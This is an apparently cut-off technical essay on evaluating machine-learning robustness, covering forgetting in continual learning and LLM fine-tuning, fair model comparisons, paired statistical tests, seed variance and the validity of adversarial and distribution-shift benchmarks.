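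Fixed features protect old classes because later training can't change them. Take a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. After the n-th example x of a class, it updates that class's average m by

$$m\leftarrow m+\frac{x-m}{n}.$$

The final average for a class is the same whatever order the examples arrive in, and examples from other classes don't affect it. Accuracy on an old class can still fall if a new class has similar features, but nothing overwrites what the classifier stored.

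A pretrained network can supply much better fixed features than a random function. *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, a summary of the same project by the research group Precog, reports that a linear classifier on pretrained features beat most methods that continually fine-tune the network or learn prompts for it. A new method that starts from a pretrained network should therefore at least beat a simple classifier on that network's frozen features. Otherwise, its high final accuracy may come entirely from pretraining.

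### Tuning on the stream used for the test

Researchers usually choose a method's settings by running it through a whole stream of tasks many times, then report its results on the same stream. A developer can't do this in practice because the later tasks haven't arrived yet. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, also found that many studies tuned settings directly on the test data.

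They propose choosing the settings on one stream and testing them on another that has the same number of tasks and classes but uses different data. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings with five class orders each, then ran the best combination on the new stream with five orders. Tuning a method for one kind of stream therefore took 150 runs, and testing it took five. The whole study included more than 8,000 experiments.

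In one test, each stream had ten tasks of ten ImageNet classes, and the two streams shared no classes. On the tuning stream, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their developers had reported. On the new stream, three of the newest methods, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, did significantly worse than older ones such as WA, BiC and PODNet. An inadequate search for settings is unlikely to be the cause, since the search had found settings that worked well on the tuning stream. BEEF also failed to train at all for some random seeds.

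DER, a 2021 method that adds a new feature network for each task, performed well on both streams. However, its parameter count grows in proportion to the number of tasks, which gives it an advantage over methods with a fixed network. BiC, BEEF and MEMO took at least as long to train as DER but were less accurate. Simple replay beat iCaRL in most of the tests on smaller datasets.

Methods that start from a pretrained network had similar problems. Cha and Cho tuned six of them on photographs of birds and tested them on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. EASE, then considered the leading method of its type, did much worse than the older RanPAC, though the two had performed about equally on the bird photographs. RanPAC was unstable on some other streams. The evidence is strong that methods tuned and tested on one stream often rank differently on another.

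Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) follow part of this advice in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, which presents a method that freezes the parts of a network most important to each task. They cite Cha and Cho's principles and choose their settings on the first task only, then keep them fixed, so later tasks aren't used for tuning. But nothing can be forgotten during the first task, so accuracy on that task can't show which settings will best preserve it later. Tuning on a complete stream of tasks from other data would show this.

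### Language models tuned only for the new task

Several recent papers argued that supervised fine-tuning makes language models forget because the example answers come from another source, and that training on the model's own answers causes little forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the difference in forgetting comes from the choice of settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to call software tools, and measured its average score on six abilities it already had. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) trains the model on its own answers, guided by a copy of the model that can see the example answer.

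| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| Supervised | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| Supervised | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 |

A developer who looked only at tool use would choose the higher learning rate, gaining 1.03 points there and losing over nine points on older abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so the gain is one more correct answer per run.

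Joshi and colleagues also repeated a comparison with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has the model write a group of answers and rewards the better ones. The table lists the change in points on the new task first, then the change on older abilities. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model and new task | Supervised, earlier settings | Supervised, new settings | GRPO |
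|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Changing the learning rate and batch size removes most of the forgetting in every row. GRPO still retains more on the smaller model, and on the larger model it gains more on IFEval with about the same amount of forgetting. These comparisons may understate how well GRPO does, because Joshi and colleagues report only one GRPO configuration for each case.

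Their main experiments tune both supervised fine-tuning and SDFT for learning and retention together. For settings λ, they maximise

$$U(\lambda)=\Delta_{\text{new}}(\lambda)+\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda),$$

where the first term is the change in accuracy on the new task and the second is the average change over nine groups of older abilities. They tested this on three new tasks: chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the US bar exam.

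| New task | Supervised: gain, loss | SDFT: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.8 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

The methods are close on the first two tasks, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam and works across a wider range of learning rates. Training on the model's own answers seems to help in some cases, though less than the earlier comparisons suggested. Tuning may not explain all the forgetting in earlier reports, because Joshi and colleagues had trouble reproducing all of it even when they tuned only for the new task.

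The average in U can hide serious losses. After supervised training on the bar exam, average accuracy on older abilities fell by 9.9 points, but accuracy in mathematics fell by 19 points. A developer who needs the model to do mathematics should set a separate limit for that loss. Joshi and colleagues also test a limit on the average loss, choosing the setting with the largest gain among those that lose no more than two or three points.

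Tuning for retention is realistic here because a developer can test old abilities while training on the new task, without using data from later tasks, which Cha and Cho object to. Testing every setting on every ability takes a lot of compute, but testing only three of the nine groups (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choices as testing all nine, on all three new tasks.

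### Comparing prompts with changes to the weights

Developers can also adapt a language model without changing its parameters, for example by rewriting its instructions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, another open model. Two revise prompts or notes, four update all the model's parameters, and two compress information into small sets of extra or modified parameters. The tasks were, in order, tool use, financial questions and biology.

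GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt, gained nearly 40 points on the financial questions but lost almost all of them during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting values. The study concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of its settings.

The paper says that every method had the same amount of computation, but its appendix documents a common training schedule only for the four methods that update all parameters. These four use batches of 32 and make one pass over 500 examples per stage, which takes about 16 updates. SDFT and the two reinforcement-learning methods also generate eight answers per prompt, which supervised fine-tuning does not. One compression method creates 8,192 question-and-answer pairs at each stage. The comparison is therefore useful for seeing how the methods behave, but it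 does not establish which would forget least with the same amount of computation.

Joshi and colleagues' objection also applies to its tuning. After each task, training continued from the checkpoint that did best on that task, regardless of how much it had forgotten. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate one tenth of SDFT's, because higher rates made it collapse. That may be sensible, but it leaves open whether SDFT would keep its advantage if each method were tuned for retention. The tool-use test has only 50 questions, and the main results use a single task order.

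A second experiment tested whether models could learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia without losing stable ones. In the main results, SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The appendix reports a repeat of the test that excluded edits that did not reflect real factual changes and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. In that version, SDFT's score on stable facts stayed level with the untrained model's, so much of the apparent forgetting came from noisy data or the scoring rule. However, SDFT did not learn the changed facts, so its stable score is another case of low forgetting with little learning.

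In a third experiment, the models predicted whether a company's share price would rise after its annual report. They trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. This could reflect accumulated skill, or the last years could have been easier to predict, because the set of future years shrinks at every stage. After the 2019 stage, only 2020 remains, with 50 test reports. Scoring the original model on the same remaining years at each stage would distinguish between the two explanations.

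### Adapting while the test data shift

Some systems keep updating during use, as the inputs shift. Without labels, they have to learn from their own predictions, so early mistakes can lead to more mistakes later. RDumb, a 2023 baseline, resets the model to its original parameters at regular intervals. On long streams, it matched or beat more elaborate methods.

Each reset discards everything the model has learned from the stream, so a method that can't beat periodic resets shows little evidence of accumulating useful knowledge over time, even if it beats a model that never adapts. Short streams may end before errors build up, so the comparison needs a long stream. Cha and Cho also list test-time adaptation among the areas where researchers tune and test on the same stream.

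### Controls for a claim of better retention

Naive sequential training, with no protection against forgetting, shows whether the stream causes enough forgetting to test a method. Joint training on all the data at once gives an approximate ceiling. Vahedifar and colleagues use these two controls as lower and upper bounds. Together they allow a simple score, the share of the gap that a method closes:

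$$\text{share}=\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{naive}}}{A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{naive}}},$$

where A is average accuracy on all tasks at the end. On Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits, naive training reached 43% and joint training 89%. Giving each task its own small network reached 67%, so it closed (67 − 43)/(89 − 43), or 52%, of the gap.

Both controls need to be tuned as carefully as the new method. A naive run with too high a learning rate forgets more than necessary and makes any method compared with it look good, as in the language-model comparisons.

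Comparing a complicated method with simple replay shows whether it does better than keeping a few old examples. Both should have the same total memory, including any saved networks, and a similar amount of computation. GDumb is a useful addition because it shows how much accuracy the stored examples provide on their own. If privacy rules forbid storing data, replay is not a practical alternative, but the comparison still shows how much accuracy is lost because of the restriction.

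The last control is to vary the task order. Ten tasks have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so evaluators can only sample a few, and they should test every method on the same ones. Five orders were enough for Cha and Cho to find that RanPAC sometimes failed badly on particular tasks. Evaluators should report the result for the worst order as well as the average, since a deployed system usually learns its tasks in only one order.

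## Designing a fair comparison between two models

The statement "model A is more robust than model B" can be about two trained networks or about the methods that produced them. Someone choosing a network to deploy only needs to compare the networks. A paper that recommends a training method has to show that the method would win again with different random choices, which takes more evidence. The same basic experiment works for adversarial attacks, distribution shift and sequential learning:

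1. State the claim, including the perturbation budget, the shifted data or the task stream, and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Give both models the same training data and, as far as possible, the same size and amount of computation.
3. Tune both with equal effort, on data that play no part in the final test.
4. Train each model several times with different random seeds. The seed determines random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the training data.
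5. Test all the trained networks on the same inputs. For an adversarial claim, design an adaptive attack for each model.
6. Compute the difference input by input, and report how much it varies between inputs and between training runs.

In an adversarial comparison, the attack on A, the supposed winner, matters most because any adversarial examples it misses make A's lead over B look too large. Missing adversarial examples for B makes the lead look too small.

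### Matching the two models

Several studies had reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters to a transformer of about 86 million, and trained the two differently. They instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters. After 100 passes through ImageNet, both networks had a clean accuracy of about 77%.

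However, they could not use the same training recipe for both models. When they trained DeiT-S adversarially with the ResNet's recipe, it lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy. When they trained the ResNet-50 with the transformer's optimiser, adversarial training collapsed. A shared recipe would have favoured the network it suited, so it is fairer to give each model its own recipe and spend equal effort on finding each one.

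Unequal tuning can easily give one model a false advantage. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the settings of 21 training methods for CIFAR-10 in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Training lasted from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, varied fivefold. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, enough to cancel the gain from a new method. When they retrained an older method, TRADES, with better settings, it achieved the best known result at the time under AutoAttack.

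The same problem affects tests on new domains. *ERM++* (2023) improved ordinary training by over 5% across five datasets by tuning neglected choices such as training length and initialisation. By comparison, none of the specialised methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* beat ordinary training's average score by more than one point.

A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning both models, which means running the same number of trials over similarly wide ranges of settings. This is often hard to check from a paper. Varoquaux's *survey of machine learning experimental methods at neurips2019 and iclr2020* found that almost half of the respondents who tuned their models did so by hand, and that they typically tried fewer than 50 configurations.

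The attack used to evaluate models during tuning can also affect which one is chosen. In one of Pang and colleagues' experiments, weakening the training attack early in training raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56% and barely changed accuracy under 10-step PGD, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 46.04%. A developer who tuned against PGD alone might have chosen the less robust network.

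Matching two models on one factor can leave them unequal on another. Two networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation, because a convolution uses each parameter at many positions in the image. Training one of them for longer may equalise clean accuracy but makes computation unequal. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so comparing only models with equal clean accuracy can hide this loss. For distribution shift, effective robustness adjusts for accuracy on the original distribution, so the models do not have to match exactly.

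When no single comparison can match two models on every factor, it makes sense to report several. Bunzel, for example, compared robust networks with ordinary ones, matching them once by year and once by architecture. If model A outperforms model B at equal computation and again at equal clean accuracy, neither factor alone explains the difference.

### What an ablation adds

Matching can rule out an explanation for A's lead, but finding out which part of A causes the lead takes an ablation. After adversarial training at 4/255, Bai and colleagues' transformer was nine points ahead of a ResNet-50 of similar size and clean accuracy. They then changed the ResNet's activation function, which each unit applies to its input, from ReLU to the transformer's GELU. GELU is smooth, whereas ReLU has a sharp corner at zero.

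| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 35.50 |

The transformer's whole lead disappeared, so it was not evidence that transformers are inherently more robust. But GELU does not always help. In Pang and colleagues' tests of a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points.

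The effects of separate components need not add up. Bai and colleagues also used an attack that pastes textured patches over at most 10% of an image, which left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 19.7% accuracy and the transformer DeiT-S with 47.7%. They suspected that the transformer's data augmentation explained the gap, so they added its three techniques to the ResNet's training. Used alone, the techniques raised accuracy by 29.4, 11.8 and 4.6 points, but all three together raised it by only 28.9. A technique that works well alone could therefore look useless when removed from the full set.

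Under distribution shift, the transformer kept a lead of 9.0 points on ImageNet-A and 9.9 on ImageNet-C. Bai and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the architecture. The ImageNet-C result is better evidence, because the filter used to build ImageNet-A puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage.

### Confidence intervals and paired tests

A model's accuracy on a test set depends partly on which inputs the set happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for tests of language models, gives formulas that also apply to image classifiers. For an accuracy p on n independent inputs, the standard error and the 95% interval are

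$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad p\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

At 70% robust accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points with 1,000 images and ±0.9 with 10,000. This interval only accounts for uncertainty from the choice of images. If the attack missed adversarial examples, the true robust accuracy may be far below the interval.

Testing two models on the same inputs, for example by attacking both on the same 1,000 images, gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than their separate confidence intervals suggest.

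| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 655 | 60 |
| A wrong | 30 | 255 |

A scores 71.5% and B 68.5%. The 910 images on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. If b is the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right, the paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{90-0.9}}{1000}\approx0.94\text{ points}.$$

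The difference of 3 points is z ≈ 3.2 standard errors, so chance in the choice of images is an unlikely explanation. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. An analyst who wrongly treated the two scores as coming from independent samples would get

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{independent}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}\approx2.05\text{ points},$$

which gives z ≈ 1.5 and an interval that includes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,700 images per model for the same precision.

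McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the two disagreement counts. Here it gives z = (60 − 30)/√90, again about 3.2.

Both calculations use a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against for test sets of fewer than a few hundred items. Suppose A is right and B is wrong on five of 100 images, and the reverse never happens. McNemar's formula gives z ≈ 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03, which is the approximate probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally accurate. Under the same assumption, the exact probability that one model is right on all five images where only one is right is 2/2^5, or about 0.06.

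The inputs must also be independent. Miller shows that a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages had a standard error three times the value calculated by assuming independence, because models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. ImageNet-C has 75 versions of each photograph, so an evaluator should treat each photograph as one group. For a claim about new hospitals, the evaluator should treat each hospital as a group.

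### Variation between training runs

The paired test compares two trained networks, so it doesn't measure how the result would change if they were trained again. Adding test images doesn't fix this, because it only makes the comparison between those two networks more precise.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Test accuracy differed by up to 1.4 points between runs. Most of this was noise from the finite test set, and he estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. For an ImageNet network, the estimated standard deviation was also 0.03 points on the ordinary ImageNet test set, but 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted test set of drawings. One training run may be enough to estimate ordinary accuracy but not accuracy under shift.

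Results can vary between training runs by much more than the sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tunes a language model, this variation was about twice the sampling error on 1,000 questions. Two training runs of Oscillatory Predictive Learning with the same listed settings differed in robust accuracy by more than 45 points.

If s is the standard deviation between runs and k the number of runs of each method, a rough standard error for the difference between methods is

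$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2+\frac{2s^2}{k}}.$$

This is slightly cautious, since s already includes some noise from the test set. For the earlier 3-point lead, with one run of each method and s = 0.7 points, z falls from 3.2 to 2.2. With s = 2 points, it falls to 1.0, and the comparison no longer supports a claim about the methods. The evaluator needs several runs to estimate s.

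Published studies usually report three to five runs. Varoquaux's survey found that authors typically gave four results per model and task, and only around half used a different seed for each experiment. In adversarial training, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) uses three runs, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) uses five runs to compare its method with ordinary adversarial training. Its method averages 54.91% under PGD and ordinary adversarial training averages 52.6%, with standard deviations below 0.2, so variation between runs can't explain the gap.

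Practice in sequential learning is similar. *Modulating Merging Strengths via Joint Loss Estimation for LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) uses three seeds for most experiments and one for the rest. *TASSO* (2026), a method for models that combine images and text, reports its main results from one seed, chosen to match the seed its main competitor used. In a check with seven seeds, the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.19 points.

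*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) used the variation measured on five tasks to simulate how often different rules for deciding whether one model is better than another give the wrong answer. One rule compared a single run of each model and accepted the leader as better if its lead was at least as large as a typical published improvement. This rule gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements.

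One recommended method is to pair runs of models A and B and calculate the share of pairs that A wins. A counts as better if the confidence interval for this share lies entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. With 50 pairs, far more than most studies run, this rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of real improvements.

Ideally, every run would also repeat the tuning, since different searches find different settings. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, producing 100 results took 1,070 hours with a new search for each result and 21 hours with one search for all of them. They suggest tuning once if necessary but varying everything else, including which data go into the training and test sets. Varying only the initial parameters, which is common, helped little.

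### Many comparisons and the best of many variants

When there are no real differences, a 5% significance threshold gives one false positive in 20 tests on average. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* (2026), which proposes a tool for testing adversarial robustness, applies it to 21 tests, so its threshold is 0.05/21, or 0.0024.

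The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × rank/m, and declares it and all smaller ones significant.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests 13 language models on 413 questions and applies McNemar's test to the 12 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The top two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are 2.9 points apart, but they disagree on 91 questions, split 52 to 39 (p = 0.17). Only two pairs have p-values below 0.05 (0.001 and 0.006). The first alone would remain significant under a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.0042, while both would under Benjamini–Hochberg. The results therefore support grouping the models into a few tiers rather than ranking them in a strict order.

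Reporting the best of many variants creates a similar bias, which can happen even when the variants differ only in their random seeds. Jordan's networks averaged 94.42% on the CIFAR-10 test set, but some seeds exceeded 95%. To check whether the high-scoring networks were better, he ranked the networks on one half of the test images and scored them on the other half. There, the top quarter beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points.

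*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that some reinforcement learning papers averaged only their best runs, which inflates their scores. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the variant on validation data, reporting how many variants they tried, and running the final test once. If a method produces a better network only on a lucky run, that network may be worth deploying, but its score overstates what the method usually achieves.

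### Fixed protocols and outside checks

Fixing the protocol before seeing any results prevents researchers from choosing the test that favours their method. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) specified eight orders for a sequence of ten biomedical text tasks in advance and ran 11 training strategies on each order. They also report GPU hours, so readers can compare how much compute the strategies used.

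The choice of task order could have decided some comparisons. A penalty method called L2 beat replay by 9.0 points in one order and lost by 7.8 in another. Zeng and colleagues paired the results by task order and found no significant advantage for L2. An adapter method, which keeps separate parameters for each task, beat replay by at least 8.8 points in all eight orders. If two methods were equally good, the probability that one of them would win all eight orders is 2/2^8, or 0.8%. With five orders, the probability of one method winning them all would be 6%.

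A hidden test set is a stronger safeguard, because developers can't tune on data they don't have. ObjectNet's images are public, but its terms forbid tuning on them, which gives nearly the same protection. In sequential learning, Cha and Cho test on a second stream of tasks that was not used for tuning. This gives similar protection, provided that the developer doesn't retune after seeing the results.

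A released checkpoint, the saved parameters of a trained network, lets other people test exactly the network that the paper describes. RobustBench maintains a public collection of checkpoints called the Model Zoo. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack repeatedly on some of these models and got stable scores, but only the attack's randomness varied between runs, so the scores give no information about how another training run would turn out.

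Outside attackers have the strongest incentive to find a defence's weaknesses, and re-tests by Croce and Hein and by Tramèr and colleagues found many. Contests such as the NeurIPS 2018 adversarial vision challenge can also attract outside attackers. Pang and colleagues note that adversarial training and TRADES were used in winning entries in such competitions.

Independent checks in sequential learning have found smaller discrepancies. *LibContinual* (2025) reran 19 methods with their original settings and five seeds, and most scores came within two points of the published ones. This suggests that most of the published scores are reproducible, but it doesn't show that the comparisons between methods are fair, because a rerun with the original settings keeps any advantage gained by tuning on the test stream.

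### Evidence for each kind of claim

The table lists the requirements for claiming that one method is better than another, including equal tuning and a lead larger than the uncertainty from both inputs and training runs. An evaluator comparing only two particular networks can ignore variation between training runs.

| Kind | Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
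| Adversarial | A has higher robust accuracy than B for a stated norm and ε | A leads on the same inputs under AutoAttack and under adaptive attacks that pass a positive control on each model | An attack within the budget brings A down to B's level or below, while equal effort against B lowers its score no further |
| Out-of-distribution | A handles a stated kind of shift better than its ordinary accuracy predicts, and better than B | A has higher shifted accuracy and effective robustness on several unseen domains, with the same pretraining for both | The lead disappears on new domains of the same kind, or when B has the same data and tuning |
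| Sequential learning | A forgets less than B without learning less | A loses less on old tasks and has at least equal accuracy on new ones, over several task orders, with equal memory and computation and settings chosen on another stream | B matches A after tuning for retention, or the lead disappears on new streams or task orders |

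## What a robustness score says about the world

Even if model A beats model B in a fair comparison on a suite, the suite may not measure the kind of robustness it is named for. For example, the labels may no longer fit the attacked images, or the suite may use attacks that few real attackers would.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Robust accuracy counts any change of label within the perturbation budget as an error, which assumes that the perturbed image still shows the same thing. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The paper's best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 that it got wrong even without an attack.

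GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 images and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

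Bartoldson and colleagues estimated people's accuracy on the whole test set by assuming that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46 | 96.46 |

Dropping the invalid images raises both the network's score and the human score, but the network stays at about 82% of the human level. The invalid images therefore exaggerate the network's distance from a perfect score, but they don't explain the gap between the network and people.

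The same study trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and extrapolated the results. The extrapolated robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, close to the human estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but the extrapolation goes far beyond the networks tested. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10^21 for the best network.

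Three raters from the research team are too few to measure human accuracy precisely. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that people might do worse against an attack designed to fool them. The 90% figure is also not a strict limit on the score. A network could in principle score 100% unless two test images with different labels are so alike that their ε-balls overlap. But to do so, it would have to label some pictures as horses when people see something else, which is undesirable in a robust classifier.

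Invalid images may become more common as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack a robust network fooled people more easily than images made to attack an ordinary one. Labels can also be wrong without an attack, as in the detection sets whose "unknown" images contain known objects.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training seems to help against non-adversarial changes too. Models on RobustBench with higher robust accuracy also tend to be more accurate on corrupted images and on photographs from other sources. Many RobustBench models beat ordinary networks on corrupted images, especially those trained against L2 perturbations. However, networks trained against L-infinity perturbations are generally worse than ordinary networks at detecting images from unknown classes.

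Results on ImageNet are less favourable. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares the same architectures with ordinary training and with adversarial training at 4/255. In each cell of the table, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for adversarial training. The ImageNet-C numbers are 100 minus the mean corruption error and the rest are percent accuracy, so higher is always better.

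| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9, 66.1 | 17.9, 9.1 | 0.1, 2.6 | 23.3, 15.3 | 35.4, 40.3 | 23.0, 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8, 77.1 | 26.3, 16.5 | 36.6, 12.2 | 53.2, 38.8 | 51.3, 56.8 | 38.2, 43.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.4, 76.8 | 25.5, 15.5 | 35.8, 13.1 | 45.6, 39.3 | 46.6, 53.5 | 32.4, 39.3 |
| ViT-B | 75.8, 73.4 | 13.2, 12.7 | 11.4, 8.9 | 34.3, 36.6 | 32.8, 50.7 | 23.7, 35.7 |

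Adversarial training helps all four networks on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and harms all four on ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. The study suggests that it makes networks rely more on shape, which stays recognizable when the style changes but looks different from a new angle. On corrupted images, only ViT-B improves. The ViT-B trained without adversarial examples may be a weak baseline, since the same architecture scores 57.5 on ImageNet-C after pretraining on a larger dataset, without adversarial training.

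Some of the harm comes from the loss of ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B is about as accurate on ImageNet as an ordinary ResNet-101 (77.1% against 77.3%). It scores much higher than the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-C (38.8 against 29.6) and ImageNet-R (56.8 against 38.7), but lower on ObjectNet. This is only a rough comparison because the architectures differ, but it suggests that adversarial training can raise effective robustness to corruption while lowering accuracy on corrupted images. If corruption were the only concern, the ordinary ConvNeXt-B would still be the better choice, since it scores 53.2 on ImageNet-C.

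*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adversarial robustness survives a distribution shift. It evaluated 706 models on adversarial attacks against images that were already corrupted or came from another source. Under L-infinity attacks, robust accuracy averaged 18 points lower than on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and 27 points lower for ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 model with the highest robust accuracy on ordinary test images, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% under shift, and robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%.

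Across all the models, a straight-line fit to ordinary robust accuracy explained over 90% of the variation in robust accuracy under most of these shifts. The fit was weaker for some shifts, including fog and noise, and on those it weakened further when Li and colleagues left out the poorer models. Ordinary robust accuracy is therefore least reliable for choosing between the best models. One method ranked 22nd on ordinary images but lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

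If the linear trend held up to 100% ordinary robust accuracy, a model would still reach only 66% under shift on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. This extrapolates far beyond existing models, and on CIFAR-10 it assumes a score that even people may not reach.

Robustness to corruption gives almost no protection against an adversary. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for corrupted images, was 83.5% accurate on the shifted CIFAR-10 images in *OODRobustBench*, but its accuracy on ordinary images under adversarial attack was 1.0%. Another leading method in that ranking scored 0.1% under attack.

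None of these studies trains a robust model on further tasks, so they leave open whether adversarial robustness survives sequential training. An evaluator could test this by filling the accuracy matrix with robust accuracies instead of clean ones. They would have to run a separate attack for each entry and a positive control for the attack after each stage, because further training might mask the gradients.

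### What a single combined score hides

Li and colleagues rank models by the mean of two numbers, robust accuracy on shifted images and robust accuracy against six attacks not used in training. The table shows two of their CIFAR-10 models. BDM adds generated images to its training data, and HE is an older adversarial training method.

| Model | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
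| BDM | 44.4 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| HE | 32.4 | 46.2 | 39.3 |

The means are nearly equal, but the models have opposite strengths. If the shifted images have weight w and the unfamiliar attacks 1 − w, HE wins when

$$32.4w+46.2(1-w)>44.4w+35.8(1-w),$$

that is, when w is below about 0.46. A small change in the weights reverses the order, and nothing in the data determines the right weights. They depend on which failures a particular user expects and how much each would cost.

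A suite should report its components separately instead of combining them into one score, because they do not all rise and fall together, as CARD-Deck and the ImageNet table show. Model rankings on even one component, such as robust accuracy, can change with ε.

### Simulated corruption as a stand-in

Researchers often use simulated corruption to validate methods meant for real shifts, because it is easy to produce and the labels are already known. ODP-Bench shows how misleading this can be for methods that predict a model's accuracy under shift without labels. Yu and colleagues had each method score a set of trained models, then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by true accuracy. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

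The table shows how many of the ten methods were effective and gives the correlations for two of the better ones. "Agreement" predicts accuracy from how often pairs of models agree. "Confidence" predicts it from the share of new images on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on familiar data.

| Test set | Shift | Effective methods | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
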